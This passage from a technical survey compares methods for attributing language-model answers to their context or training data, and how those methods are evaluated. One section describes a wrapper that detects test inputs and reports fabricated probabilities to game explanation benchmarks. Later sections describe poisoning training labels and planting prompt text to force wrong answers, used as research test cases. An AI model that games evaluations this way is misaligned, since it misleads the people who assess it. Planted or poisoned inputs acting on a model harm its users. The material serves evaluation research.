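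Combining shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by how well an approximation identifies the few segments with unusually high exact scores. By this measure, AttriBoT beat earlier methods that used similar amounts of compute in nearly all their comparisons. Deleting one segment at a time misses duplicated information, and none of the shortcuts helps with this, so Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates first.

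No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-*k* test when *k* is 1, because exact leave-one-out picks the segment whose removal causes the largest drop. An approximation such as AttriBoT can pick a different segment and score lower. On HotpotQA with the Llama model, Trinh and colleagues report a drop of 41.7 for ContextCite's top segment and 23.3 for AttriBoT's, but with Qwen3-8B the drops are 45.2 and 92.2. If both methods were explaining the same answers, AttriBoT must often have missed the most influential segment in the Llama runs.

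Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid deleting anything when they attribute a new answer. Their method, AT2, uses the attention weights that the model computes anyway. A model has many attention heads, components that each weigh earlier tokens in their own way, and only some of them are informative about which text matters. AT2 learns one coefficient θ for each head *h* in each layer ℓ, and scores a segment by

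$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i),$$

where Attn is the attention that the head gives to the segment's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The training data come from random deletions, 32 for each of 2,000 examples, and the coefficients are chosen so that the scores predict what those deletions do to the answer's probability. That takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but only once. Attributing a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single pass. On the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new ContextCite-style model to each answer with many deletions, even when AT2 had learned its coefficients from a general set of instructions instead of the task at hand.

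*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that about √log(1/ε)/ε model evaluations are enough to estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, however long the prompt is. It also proves that no method with the same kind of access can reduce that number by more than a constant factor. The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, roughly that the output changes smoothly as the model gradually ignores a token. The algorithm also needs derivatives from inside the model.

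### The problem with a fixed wording

The main objection to all these methods is that they score one particular string of words. Suppose deleting sentence C, about the Beatles, makes the model a little terser:

| Answer | With all four sentences | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| He was 25 years old. | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| He was 25. | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| He was some other age. | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The log-probability drop is ln(0.60/0.20) ≈ 1.10, nearly twice the drop for deleting B in the earlier example. But the model is just as likely as before to give the age as 25. Worledge and colleagues' example of the moon's diameter in metres and kilometres raises the same problem for training data. Comparing regenerated answers can at least show that the two sentences mean the same thing, if the similarity measure can recognise this.

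One remedy is to score only the words of interest. ContextCite can attribute any continuous stretch of an answer, given the words before it. In this example, the probability of "25" after "He was" is 0.90 in both columns, so scoring "25" alone shows no drop.

But earlier words in the response can reveal the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from the context, but an attribution for the second sentence may identify no source, because the first sentence remains in the model's input when it scores the second. Regenerating the whole answer without the source avoids this, since the model would have to generate the first sentence again. Nguyen's measurements suggest that a model's earlier words can have a large influence. On 120 short questions, a gradient-based method gave 29% of the attribution for each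 new token to the model's earlier words, compared with 25% to the question.

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) also compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just the original one, with and without the context at every position in the answer. This detects changes among the alternatives, but it would still register harmless changes of wording, and the model is still given the original answer up to each position.

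The size of a change also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-probability. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.50 lowers the log-probability by 0.59, while a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers it by 0.69, though hardly anyone would notice the second. For a single answer, leave-one-out ranks the segments in the same order on either scale, because the logarithm preserves order. Gradient-based methods can rank them differently. In Nguyen's experiment, the rankings of prompt tokens for probability and log-probability had a correlation of only 0.47.

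### Who has access to the probabilities

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can compute all of these quantities. Access to them through commercial models is patchy and has changed over time. Google added log-probabilities to the Gemini API on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Later, a developer in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped working and now returned an error that the models did not support the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash lacked log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

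A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked log-probabilities since o1-preview. A developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got them by turning reasoning off, but lost them again after asking for output in a fixed JSON format. These are users' reports about particular models, so anyone planning a test should check whether the model they intend to use provides log-probabilities.

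Where the Gemini feature works, it gives probabilities for newly generated tokens and their most likely alternatives. That can be enough to test a one-token answer, because if the model now writes "24", the original "25" may still be on the list with its probability. For a longer answer, the method stops working once a token differs, because all later probabilities are then conditioned on different words.

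AttriBoT's use of a smaller model suggests getting around this by having an open-weight model score the commercial model's answer. Liu and colleagues tried stand-ins from a different family, such as a Mistral model for Llama, and found the attributions somewhat less accurate. They could measure that loss because they had Llama's own probabilities for comparison, which users of a closed model lack.

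## The case for checking whether the cited text supports the claim

Most readers of an AI-written answer want to know whether the source cited beside a sentence supports it. Removal tests and log-probability drops instead measure how a model behaves when its input changes. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of wrong medical advice that a model credits to a trustworthy source. They cite an audit of AI search engines, including New Bing and Perplexity, in which the references fully supported only 52% of the statements, and they point out that users have to check the references themselves.

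On this view, an attribution is good if the text it selects supports the claim, and an automatic measure of support is good if it agrees with human readers. Checking support requires only the claim and the passage, so it works on any published answer, whichever model wrote it. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, add that a pointer to a source lets readers judge how trustworthy it is and saves human evaluators from searching for evidence. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) applies this standard to attribution methods, comparing the sentences they select with those that humans labeled as supporting the answer. Pan and colleagues ran the same kind of test against the marked sentences in HotpotQA.

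Yue and colleagues distinguish two ways a citation can fail. In one of their examples, an answer says German unemployment in 2020 was 4.31% but cites a page that gives 3.81%, so the source contradicts the claim. In another, an answer gives the petrol price in California but cites an article that mentions only the national average. They call this citation extrapolatory because the source lacks the information needed to judge the claim.

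### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues' test asks whether a reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". It works only if *s* makes sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" doesn't, because the reader can't tell who he was or when he was that age. The rater therefore has to work out the full meaning, "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released", and apply the test to that.

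Raters do this in two steps. First, they see the answer and the conversation without the source, and say whether they can understand everything in the answer. Hiding the source keeps them from using it to fill in what a vague answer left out. Then they see the source and say whether it supports all the information in the answer, so a single unsupported detail is enough for a "no".

The test allows some inference. The number 25 does not appear in sentence A or B, so the reader has to subtract. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes likewise support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, provided the reader knows which three films it consists of. But passing the test does not make a claim true, because a wrong age calculated from a wrong year in sentence B would still pass.

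People apply the test fairly consistently. Five raters judged each answer, and pairs of raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time across four datasets. They agreed with two experts less often, 78% of the time on conversational questions and 86% on news summaries. On the conversational questions, most of those disagreements were about names, such as whether a document that says only "mayer" supports a claim about John Mayer. This ambiguity also affects the evaluation of any automatic measure of support, because the labels used to check it contain the same ambiguity.

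### Entailment models in place of raters

Each human judgment in the search-engine audit cost about a dollar, so researchers often use an entailment model instead. This classifier estimates the probability that one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The cited passage is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Bohnet and colleagues called their version AutoAIS. It used an 11-billion-parameter model and counted a claim as supported if the probability was at least 0.5.

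Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, extended the idea to sentences with several citations. Write φ(*P*, *s*) = 1 if the entailment model finds that *P* implies *s*, and 0 otherwise. A sentence *s* with citations *C* has a citation recall of 1 if φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. A citation *c* is irrelevant if

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1,$$

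that is, if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the others support it without *c*. Suppose an answer cites A, B and C for Harrison's age. C is irrelevant, because A and B imply the age without it. A is not, because B and C don't. The second condition is a removal test, but it removes text from the entailment model's input and not from that of the model that wrote the answer.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, the automatic scores agreed reasonably well with human judgments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two judges agree on 90% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Agreement was lower for precision partly because the entailment model cannot detect partial support. On medical summaries, *TracSum* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.61 between entailment-based scores and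 human ones.

Averaging automatic scores hides many errors on individual claims. Bohnet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between AutoAIS and human ratings of whole question-answering systems, but the correlation on individual questions was much lower and varied by system. These errors also matter more when a system selects answers by their automatic score. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On one dataset, this raised the automatic score from 75.3 to 83.9 but the human score only from 74.7 to 79.3, about half as much.

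### Eight scorers on the same claims

Ding and colleagues, writing in June 2026, asked whether a support measure that works on one dataset can be trusted on another. They tested eight scorers:

- word overlap (Jaccard similarity, the share of all the words in two texts that appear in both);
- cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, from two encoders called MiniLM and MPNet;
- a fixed blend of word overlap and MiniLM similarity;
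- BERTScore;
- two entailment models, one trained on the general-purpose dataset MNLI and one that also learned from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset;
- MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents.

BERTScore here compares a claim with its evidence, so the results don't directly measure how well it compares two answers in a removal test.

The evaluation has three separate tasks. In the first, a scorer must rank a relevant passage above others. In the second, it must predict whether people judged that the cited evidence supports a sentence from a generated answer. In the third, it must make the same prediction for short fact-checking claims from the VitaminC dataset.

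Most of the data for the second task comes from *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which converted several datasets to the same two labels, attributable or not, with equal numbers of each. Ding and colleagues used 1,610 claims from four of these datasets. AttributedQA (230 claims) has short factual answers, LFQA (168) has long explanations, Stanford-GenSearch (600) comes from AI search engines, and ExpertQA (612) has questions that specialists wrote. They also added 2,150 claims from HAGRID, another set of long answers.

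The measure is again AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Suppose three supported claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The supported claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported", so it can be used to compare scorers that use different scales.

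| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 | 0.619 |
| MiniLM | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| MPNet | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | **0.618** | 0.750 | 0.609 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 | 0.628 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | **0.909** | **0.838** | 0.569 | 0.793 | 0.596 |
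| Entailment (MNLI) | **0.904** | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | **0.800** | 0.811 |
| Entailment (FEVER) | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 | **0.894** |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 | 0.810 |

The MNLI entailment model is the best scorer on AttributedQA, at 0.904, but is close to guessing on LFQA, at 0.531. BERTScore rises from 0.692 on AttributedQA to 0.909 on LFQA. Of the 28 pairs of scorers, 23 are in the opposite order on the two datasets, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of −0.64. Difficulty alone could not reverse the ranking, though a harder dataset could lower every score.

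BERTScore ranks first on two of the six datasets and last on VitaminC, where changing one number or name can probably make a claim false while keeping most of its words. On LFQA, even plain word overlap reaches 0.802, which suggests that unsupported claims there tend to use different words from the evidence. BERTScore's success on LFQA may therefore be weak evidence that it can recognise support when the wording is similar.

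The entailment model's failure is harder to explain. LFQA's evidence averages 321 words, compared with 103 for AttributedQA, and this kind of model may be bad at combining facts from many sentences. But doubling its input limit left its AUROC at 0.527. On evidence of similar length (89 to 180 words), it scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and only 0.597 on ExpertQA. Long answers can't be the whole reason either, since the same model is the best scorer on HAGRID, although HAGRID's evidence is short. Some other entailment models do better on LFQA. The FEVER-trained one reaches 0.720, and Li and colleagues had good results with a much larger one.

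No scorer does well on ExpertQA, where the best AUROC is 0.618 and BERTScore gets 0.569. The labels may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's mistakes across their benchmark and found that about two-thirds came from missing fine details or failing to draw an inference. But in about 27%, the human annotators had seen a whole web page while the model received only an extract, so the model may have judged its extract correctly.

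Different measures again did best on the passage-ranking task. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, MPNet picked a passage from the right example 93% of the time, compared with 59% for an entailment model. On HotpotQA, the same entailment model did best, at 98%. Ding and colleagues did not run BERTScore on this task.

### What it costs to pick the wrong scorer

A researcher with a new dataset and no labels would naturally choose the scorer that did best on other datasets. Ding and colleagues simulated this choice with a leave-one-dataset-out test on the four AttributionBench sources. They held out one dataset, chose the scorer with the highest average AUROC on the other three, and measured how far it fell short of the best scorer on the held-out dataset. Readers can reconstruct each step from the table above.

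| Dataset set aside | Best on average elsewhere | Its AUROC | Best available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | Entailment (MNLI) | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average shortfall is 0.172. Using the MNLI entailment model everywhere would have been better by 0.060, even though it failed on LFQA. Choosing the scorer with the smallest worst-case shortfall on the other three datasets picks the same scorers and so gives the same average.

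MiniCheck is the safest default, with an average shortfall of 0.044 when used on all four datasets. That figure benefits from hindsight, because Ding and colleagues used the same datasets to identify MiniCheck as the best fixed choice. MiniCheck also had the smallest average shortfall, 0.015, on eight other datasets, where four different scorers came first at least once. This is useful evidence for MiniCheck, although the eight datasets come from a benchmark that its developers published with it.

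The LFQA results rest on only 168 claims. BERTScore's lead over the MNLI model is far too large to be chance (a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.50), but its 0.058 lead over MiniCheck could be. Ding and colleagues note that all the support datasets are in English and that, because VitaminC is their only fact-checking dataset, they can't separate the effect of the task from that of the subject matter. They also note that they compared scorers on individual claims, without testing whether changing the scorer would alter the ranking of whole question-answering systems. The 0.96 correlation that Bohnet and colleagues found suggests that system rankings may be more stable, but they measured it on the kind of short factual answers where entailment models do best.

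### Language models as judges

A more capable model can read the passage and directly rate how well it supports the claim. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 give a support score to 120 claims from each of the four sources.

| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of the eight scorers |
|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| LFQA | 0.878 | 0.909 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.794 | 0.838 |
| ExpertQA | 0.731 | 0.618 |

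The judge's results were never close to chance, and on ExpertQA it was well ahead. It also cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and can give different scores on different runs. Ding and colleagues got no usable score for 15% of the claims, and counting those as 0.5 lowers the four results by 0.02 to 0.03. They also cut the evidence off at 1,500 characters, which is shorter than a typical LFQA passage, so the judge may have missed some supporting text.

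If language models write the labels, their agreement with each other is poor evidence that they match human judgment. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 claims as attributable or not. The two models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83, but with the human labels at only about 0.47. Their accuracy against the human labels was 93% and 88% on AttributedQA, and 58% and 63% on ExpertQA. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) has this problem because it compares eight model judges against labels of factual support from a panel of six language models.

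Other comparisons between language models and human assessors are mixed. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), human assessors found no support in 35% of 6,742 judgments, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. *FACTUM* (2026) reports better agreement, with a kappa of 0.68 between a Llama model and people, close to the 0.71 between two human assessors. That check covered 100 judgments and limited the model to narrow questions about whether a source attests a statement.

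### Calibrating on human labels

Scorers that separate supported from unsupported claims equally well can still give very different error rates if their cut-offs differ. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific literature. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. In a separate test, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the claims that people had labelled as supported, so many of the citations it rejected were probably fine. In a comparison of three of the checkers on 300 citations, 60% to 80% of the citations that one checker flagged as unsupported were accepted by another.

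Goo and colleagues therefore set the cut-off with human labels, using a method called split conformal calibration:

1. Collect *n* citations that human labels mark as unsupported, and run the checker on each.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share of unsupported citations that may slip through, α, and take the score in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cut-off.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below it.

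With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the 90th score. This holds however good or bad the checker is, but a poor checker will flag more supported citations.

The guarantee depends on the new citations resembling the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues calibrated the checker on wrong passages from the same paper as the right one, which were easy to reject. With a cut-off meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations, it caught only 37% in a harder set where people had labelled the claims. Recalibrating on citations like those in the new setting restores the guarantee but requires more manual review. Ding and colleagues similarly recommend choosing a scorer by labelling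 a sample from the target dataset and comparing the candidates on it.

### Support from a text the model never used

Even perfect labels of support would not show whether the model used the text. Bohnet and colleagues tested systems in which a language model first answered from memory and a search engine then looked for a Wikipedia paragraph to cite. In the best of these, raters found that the paragraph supported the answer 55.6% of the time. The paragraph cannot have influenced the answer through the prompt, because the search came after the answer. Replacing the neural search with a keyword search lowered the figure to 49.1%, though the model produced its answers in the same way.

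Rashkin and colleagues found something similar with models that never received the source document. The document supported 22% to 25% of the answers that raters could understand. Later studies, such as Wallat and colleagues' work on post-rationalization, look for the same mismatch in models that are given the cited text.

A reader who only wants to confirm Harrison's age may not care how the model got the answer, but a developer trying to correct a wrong answer needs to know which text the model used.

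## The case that removal tests are circular, and tests where the source is known

Removal tests are meant to show which text a model used, whether they measure log-probabilities or compare answers. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that these tests can't show this, because a removal test is itself an attribution method. On this argument, a good result shows only that two attribution methods agree.

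A removal test with *k* = 1 rates each method by the leave-one-out score of its top segment, so no method can beat leave-one-out on it. With a larger *k*, the test scores groups of segments, but it still measures importance by deletion. Scoring the new answers with BERTScore, as Pan and colleagues did for CAMAB, changes only how the test measures the effect of deletion.

### One classifier, three winners

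Ju and colleagues tested this on a BERT classifier that labels sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative, with 86.4% accuracy. They compared three attribution methods, which would score the word "good" in "a good film" in different ways:

- Leave-one-out deletes "good".
- Marg replaces "good" with other words that would be likely in that position, and averages over them.
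- HEDGE keeps "good" and replaces the other words with blank padding.

One of their metrics is the average fall in the probability of the predicted label after changing the top *k*% of words, known as AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,p(\hat y_i \mid x_i) - p(\hat y_i \mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})\,\Big].$$

Here *x*ᵢ is one of *N* sentences, *ŷ*ᵢ its predicted label, and *x̃*ᵢ the changed sentence. The other metric, AUC, is the area under the curve of that probability as more words change, so a steep fall gives a small area. The HEDGE and Marg papers each used one of these metrics with a different way of changing the text. Ju and colleagues swapped the ways of changing the text and added a third, which pads the words with the lowest scores.

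| Change to the text | Metric | Better score | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete top-ranked words | AOPC | Higher | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete top-ranked words | AUC | Lower | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace top-ranked words | AOPC | Higher | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replace top-ranked words | AUC | Lower | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| Pad low-ranked words | AOPC | Higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
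| Pad low-ranked words | AUC | Higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

The method whose procedure most resembles the test does best each time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar advantage for attributions computed and tested with the same scalarizer.

HEDGE comes last in all four removal tests and first only in the keep-only test, which pads the unimportant words. Removal and keep-only tests measure different things, so they can reasonably disagree. The reversal between leave-one-out and Marg is more troubling, because the tests differ only in whether they delete words or replace them. Marg leads by just 0.013 on AOPC with replacement, and Ju and colleagues report no error bars, but the same reversal appears on AUC with larger gaps. All of these results come from one classifier on one dataset.

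Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank attribution methods, because nothing establishes which change to the text is the right one. They also reject human labels as an answer key. They trained a model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model gave the same answer 64.0% of the time, although a person would call the question essential. This is itself a removal test, and it seems a good way to show that the model often doesn't need the question.

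### Shortened text as unfamiliar input

A model trained on complete texts may behave oddly when it gets fragments. If its confidence falls, the cause could be the missing content or the unfamiliar form of the remaining text.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. Their classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new models trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new model after removing the top-ranked pixels. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings on this test. However, as Hooker and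 colleagues acknowledge, the retrained model is not the one the attribution explains. Retraining a large language model for every comparison would also take far too much compute.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that when a trained model's output drops after someone changes its input, the change clearly caused the drop. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike any in that data, the output depends partly on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. In their example, a classifier is trained on single words, and its predictions are explained by replacing each word with a mask token. The model never saw that token in training, so the explanation rests on comparing its prediction with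 an almost arbitrary number.

Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on shortened inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also made many explanations look worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the removal score for the best of many random selections fell from 55.8 to 31.6. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors scored above LIME on the keep-only test for the ordinary model and below it for the retrained one, though the best method stayed the same. Unfamiliar input can therefore affect both the size of the scores and the order of the methods.

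Deleting one sentence from a prompt is much milder than blanking 90% of an image, and language models regularly process contexts of many lengths. But the deletion can still damage the surrounding text. Sentence B calls *Wonderwall Music* "his first solo album", so deleting sentence A removes both a birth date and the only indication in the retrieved text of whose album it was.

Later researchers have tried more natural replacements. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a generator to rewrite the text so that it stays close to what the model normally receives. Different generators gave consistent results, while other ways of replacing words did not. However, *ICE* (2026) warns that words drawn from similar texts may preserve some of the information that the test was supposed to remove, which would make an attribution look less faithful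 than it is. *ICE* also finds that results still depend on how the test changes the text, including in six languages other than English, so more natural replacements don't establish which change is the right one.

### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found a way to get high scores on the removal and keep-only tests without changing the explanations. They put a wrapper around a text classifier:

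1. Train a detector to recognise whether an input is a complete text, the top-ranked words alone, or the text without those words.
2. For a complete text, return the original classifier's output.
3. For the top-ranked words alone, report a probability of 1 for the predicted label.
4. For the text without them, report a probability of 0.

If the classifier gives its label a probability of *c* on the complete text, the removal score is *c* − 0. Hsia and colleagues define the keep-only score so that higher is better, which makes it 1 − *c*. The two scores add up to 1, the highest possible total.

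On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 with the wrapper, but the removal scores rose sharply:

| Source of the highlighted words | Removal score | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights with the wrapper scored better than LIME without it. This is a serious problem for comparing removal scores across models. It matters less for comparing attribution methods on one ordinary model, since the trick changes only the model. Ju and colleagues argue that such attacks fail when researchers can inspect the model, but users of a commercial API can't inspect it.

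Other tricks alter only the attribution. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the attribution maps of image classifiers before running ROAR. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map more informative about it. Yet a standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and improved the score on ROAD, a later version of the test, in 78 of 81. The likely reason is that blurring turns scattered pixels into solid patches, which hide more of the object. Models retrained on bird photographs were 71% accurate when the photographs were missing a random half of their pixels, but 28% accurate when they were missing a random rectangle of the same area.

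Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution's score can improve even when the attribution loses all information about the model. In their example, the correct label is the first of two random bits. The original attribution points to either bit, depending on the model, so removing the bit it points to destroys the label only half the time. If a processing step makes the attribution always point to the first bit, removal destroys the label every time. The processed attribution gets the better score, although it would be the same for any model.

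Attempts to prevent gaming have had limited success. The earlier EVAL-X method scores explanations with a separate classifier trained on texts with random words hidden. Hsia and colleagues gamed it by highlighting the ten words most typical of the predicted label, without examining how the model reached its prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses a narrower problem. Some tests weaken words in proportion to their scores instead of deleting them, so an attribution can do well on a keep-only test just by retaining more information. The paper proposes adjusting the scores so that every method retains the same expected amount, much as ordinary removal tests fix *k*.

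### What a definition based on removal can rescue

The charge of circularity assumes that removal is a proxy for something else. If "sentence A contributed to the answer" means only that the answer would be less probable without A, then deleting A measures the contribution directly. Leave-one-out performs best at *k* = 1 because it computes that drop in probability.

Other methods only estimate the effects of deletion, and their estimates can be wrong. Trinh and colleagues describe the linear datamodeling score as a test of whether a method predicts the relative effects of different deletions. A method can fail that test, so passing it is informative.

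This view also makes Ju and colleagues' results less paradoxical. Leave-one-out estimates the effect of removing a word, Marg estimates the effect of replacing it with another word, and HEDGE estimates the effect of removing most other words. A developer who plans to delete an outdated document needs a deletion test, but a replacement test is more relevant if the developer plans to replace the document with a corrected version.

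This defence covers some claims about the Harrison answer and not others.

| Claim | Can a removal test establish it? |
|---|---|
| Deleting A and B would change this answer | Yes, if the measure of change is reliable |
| One method predicts the effects of deletions better than another | Yes, for the models, deletions and measure tested |
| Replacing the birth date in A would change the answer | No, this needs a replacement test |
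| The model ignored C, because deleting it changes nothing | No, other text or the model's memory may supply the same information |
| The model subtracted the year in A from the year in B | No, the two sentences might only have helped it recall a memorised age |

*ICE* distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Removal tests can show how the output responds to the input, but finding out how the model computed that output would require examining the model's internals. Rezaee and colleagues similarly say that their removal test estimates behavioural influence.

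The defence is weaker when the test compares answers. Researchers use a fall in BERTScore as a proxy for a change in the answer's meaning, so they need separate evidence that it tracks such changes. Redefining attribution doesn't remove Hase and colleagues' objection either, since someone who sees sentence A highlighted may still take the highlight as an account of the model's reasoning.

### Corrupted training labels

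Sceptics can avoid the circularity by building test cases where they already know the source and checking whether an attribution method finds it. The score then doesn't depend on deletion or text similarity.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, do this for training data. In an older benchmark, the correct sources for a fact were the training sentences that stated it. These share many words with the question, so keyword search can find them without any information about the model. *DATE-LM* reduces this overlap as follows:

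1. Choose 20 answers, such as "Italy", that are each correct for many questions.
2. In half of the training examples with that answer, replace it with the same wrong one, such as "Canada". One example then places the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, in Canada.
3. Add 3,000 unrelated facts and fine-tune the model on everything.
4. Ask new questions with the same true answer, and keep those for which the model gives the planted wrong answer in all five runs. One asks where Pietro Ferrero died.
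5. Check whether the attribution method ranks the corrupted examples near the top.

A question about Ferrero's death has little in common with a sentence about cheese, so keyword search is much less useful. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Recall is the share of the correct training examples that a method placed in its top 50. The last column shows how often the model still gave the planted wrong answers after Jiao and colleagues deleted each method's top ten examples per answer and retrained it.

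| Method | What it compares | Recall, older benchmark | Recall, corrupted labels | Wrong answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words | 0.866 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Rep-Sim | The model's internal representations | 0.370 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Grad-Sim | Direction of the training updates | 0.257 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | Direction of the training updates, with other adjustments | 0.036 | 0.491 | 23.0% |
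| Grad-Dot | Direction and size of the training updates | 0.013 | 0.226 | 32.5% |

With corrupted labels, BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, goes from far ahead to well behind. But not every similarity measure falls behind. Rep-Sim, which Jiao and colleagues count as a baseline rather than an attribution method, does as well as Grad-Sim and much better than Grad-Dot.

Rep-Sim and Grad-Sim found almost the same share of corrupted examples, but deleting Grad-Sim's top ten nearly eliminated the wrong answers, while deleting Rep-Sim's left a fifth of them. Some corrupted examples probably mattered more than others, and recall counts them all equally. The removal test therefore gave Jiao and colleagues information that the known source did not. They didn't test random deletion here, so it is unclear how many wrong answers any retraining would have eliminated.

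The older benchmark shows a larger mismatch. BM25 was far better than LESS at finding the sentences that stated a fact, but deleting LESS's top ten lowered the model's accuracy more, to 29%, compared with 39% after deleting BM25's. The model may have learned a fact from sentences other than the ones that best support it.

### Planted text in the prompt

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to prompts. The researchers plant text that causes a particular wrong answer, then use each method to find the five passages most responsible for it. Their method, also called TracLLM, scores groups of passages, discards the lowest-scoring groups, and splits the rest until single passages remain.

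The table shows precision, the share of the five chosen passages that contained planted text. MuSiQue has long documents and questions that require several facts, while the NQ questions come with 50 retrieved passages. Both tests used five planted texts.

| Method | MuSiQue | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.83 |
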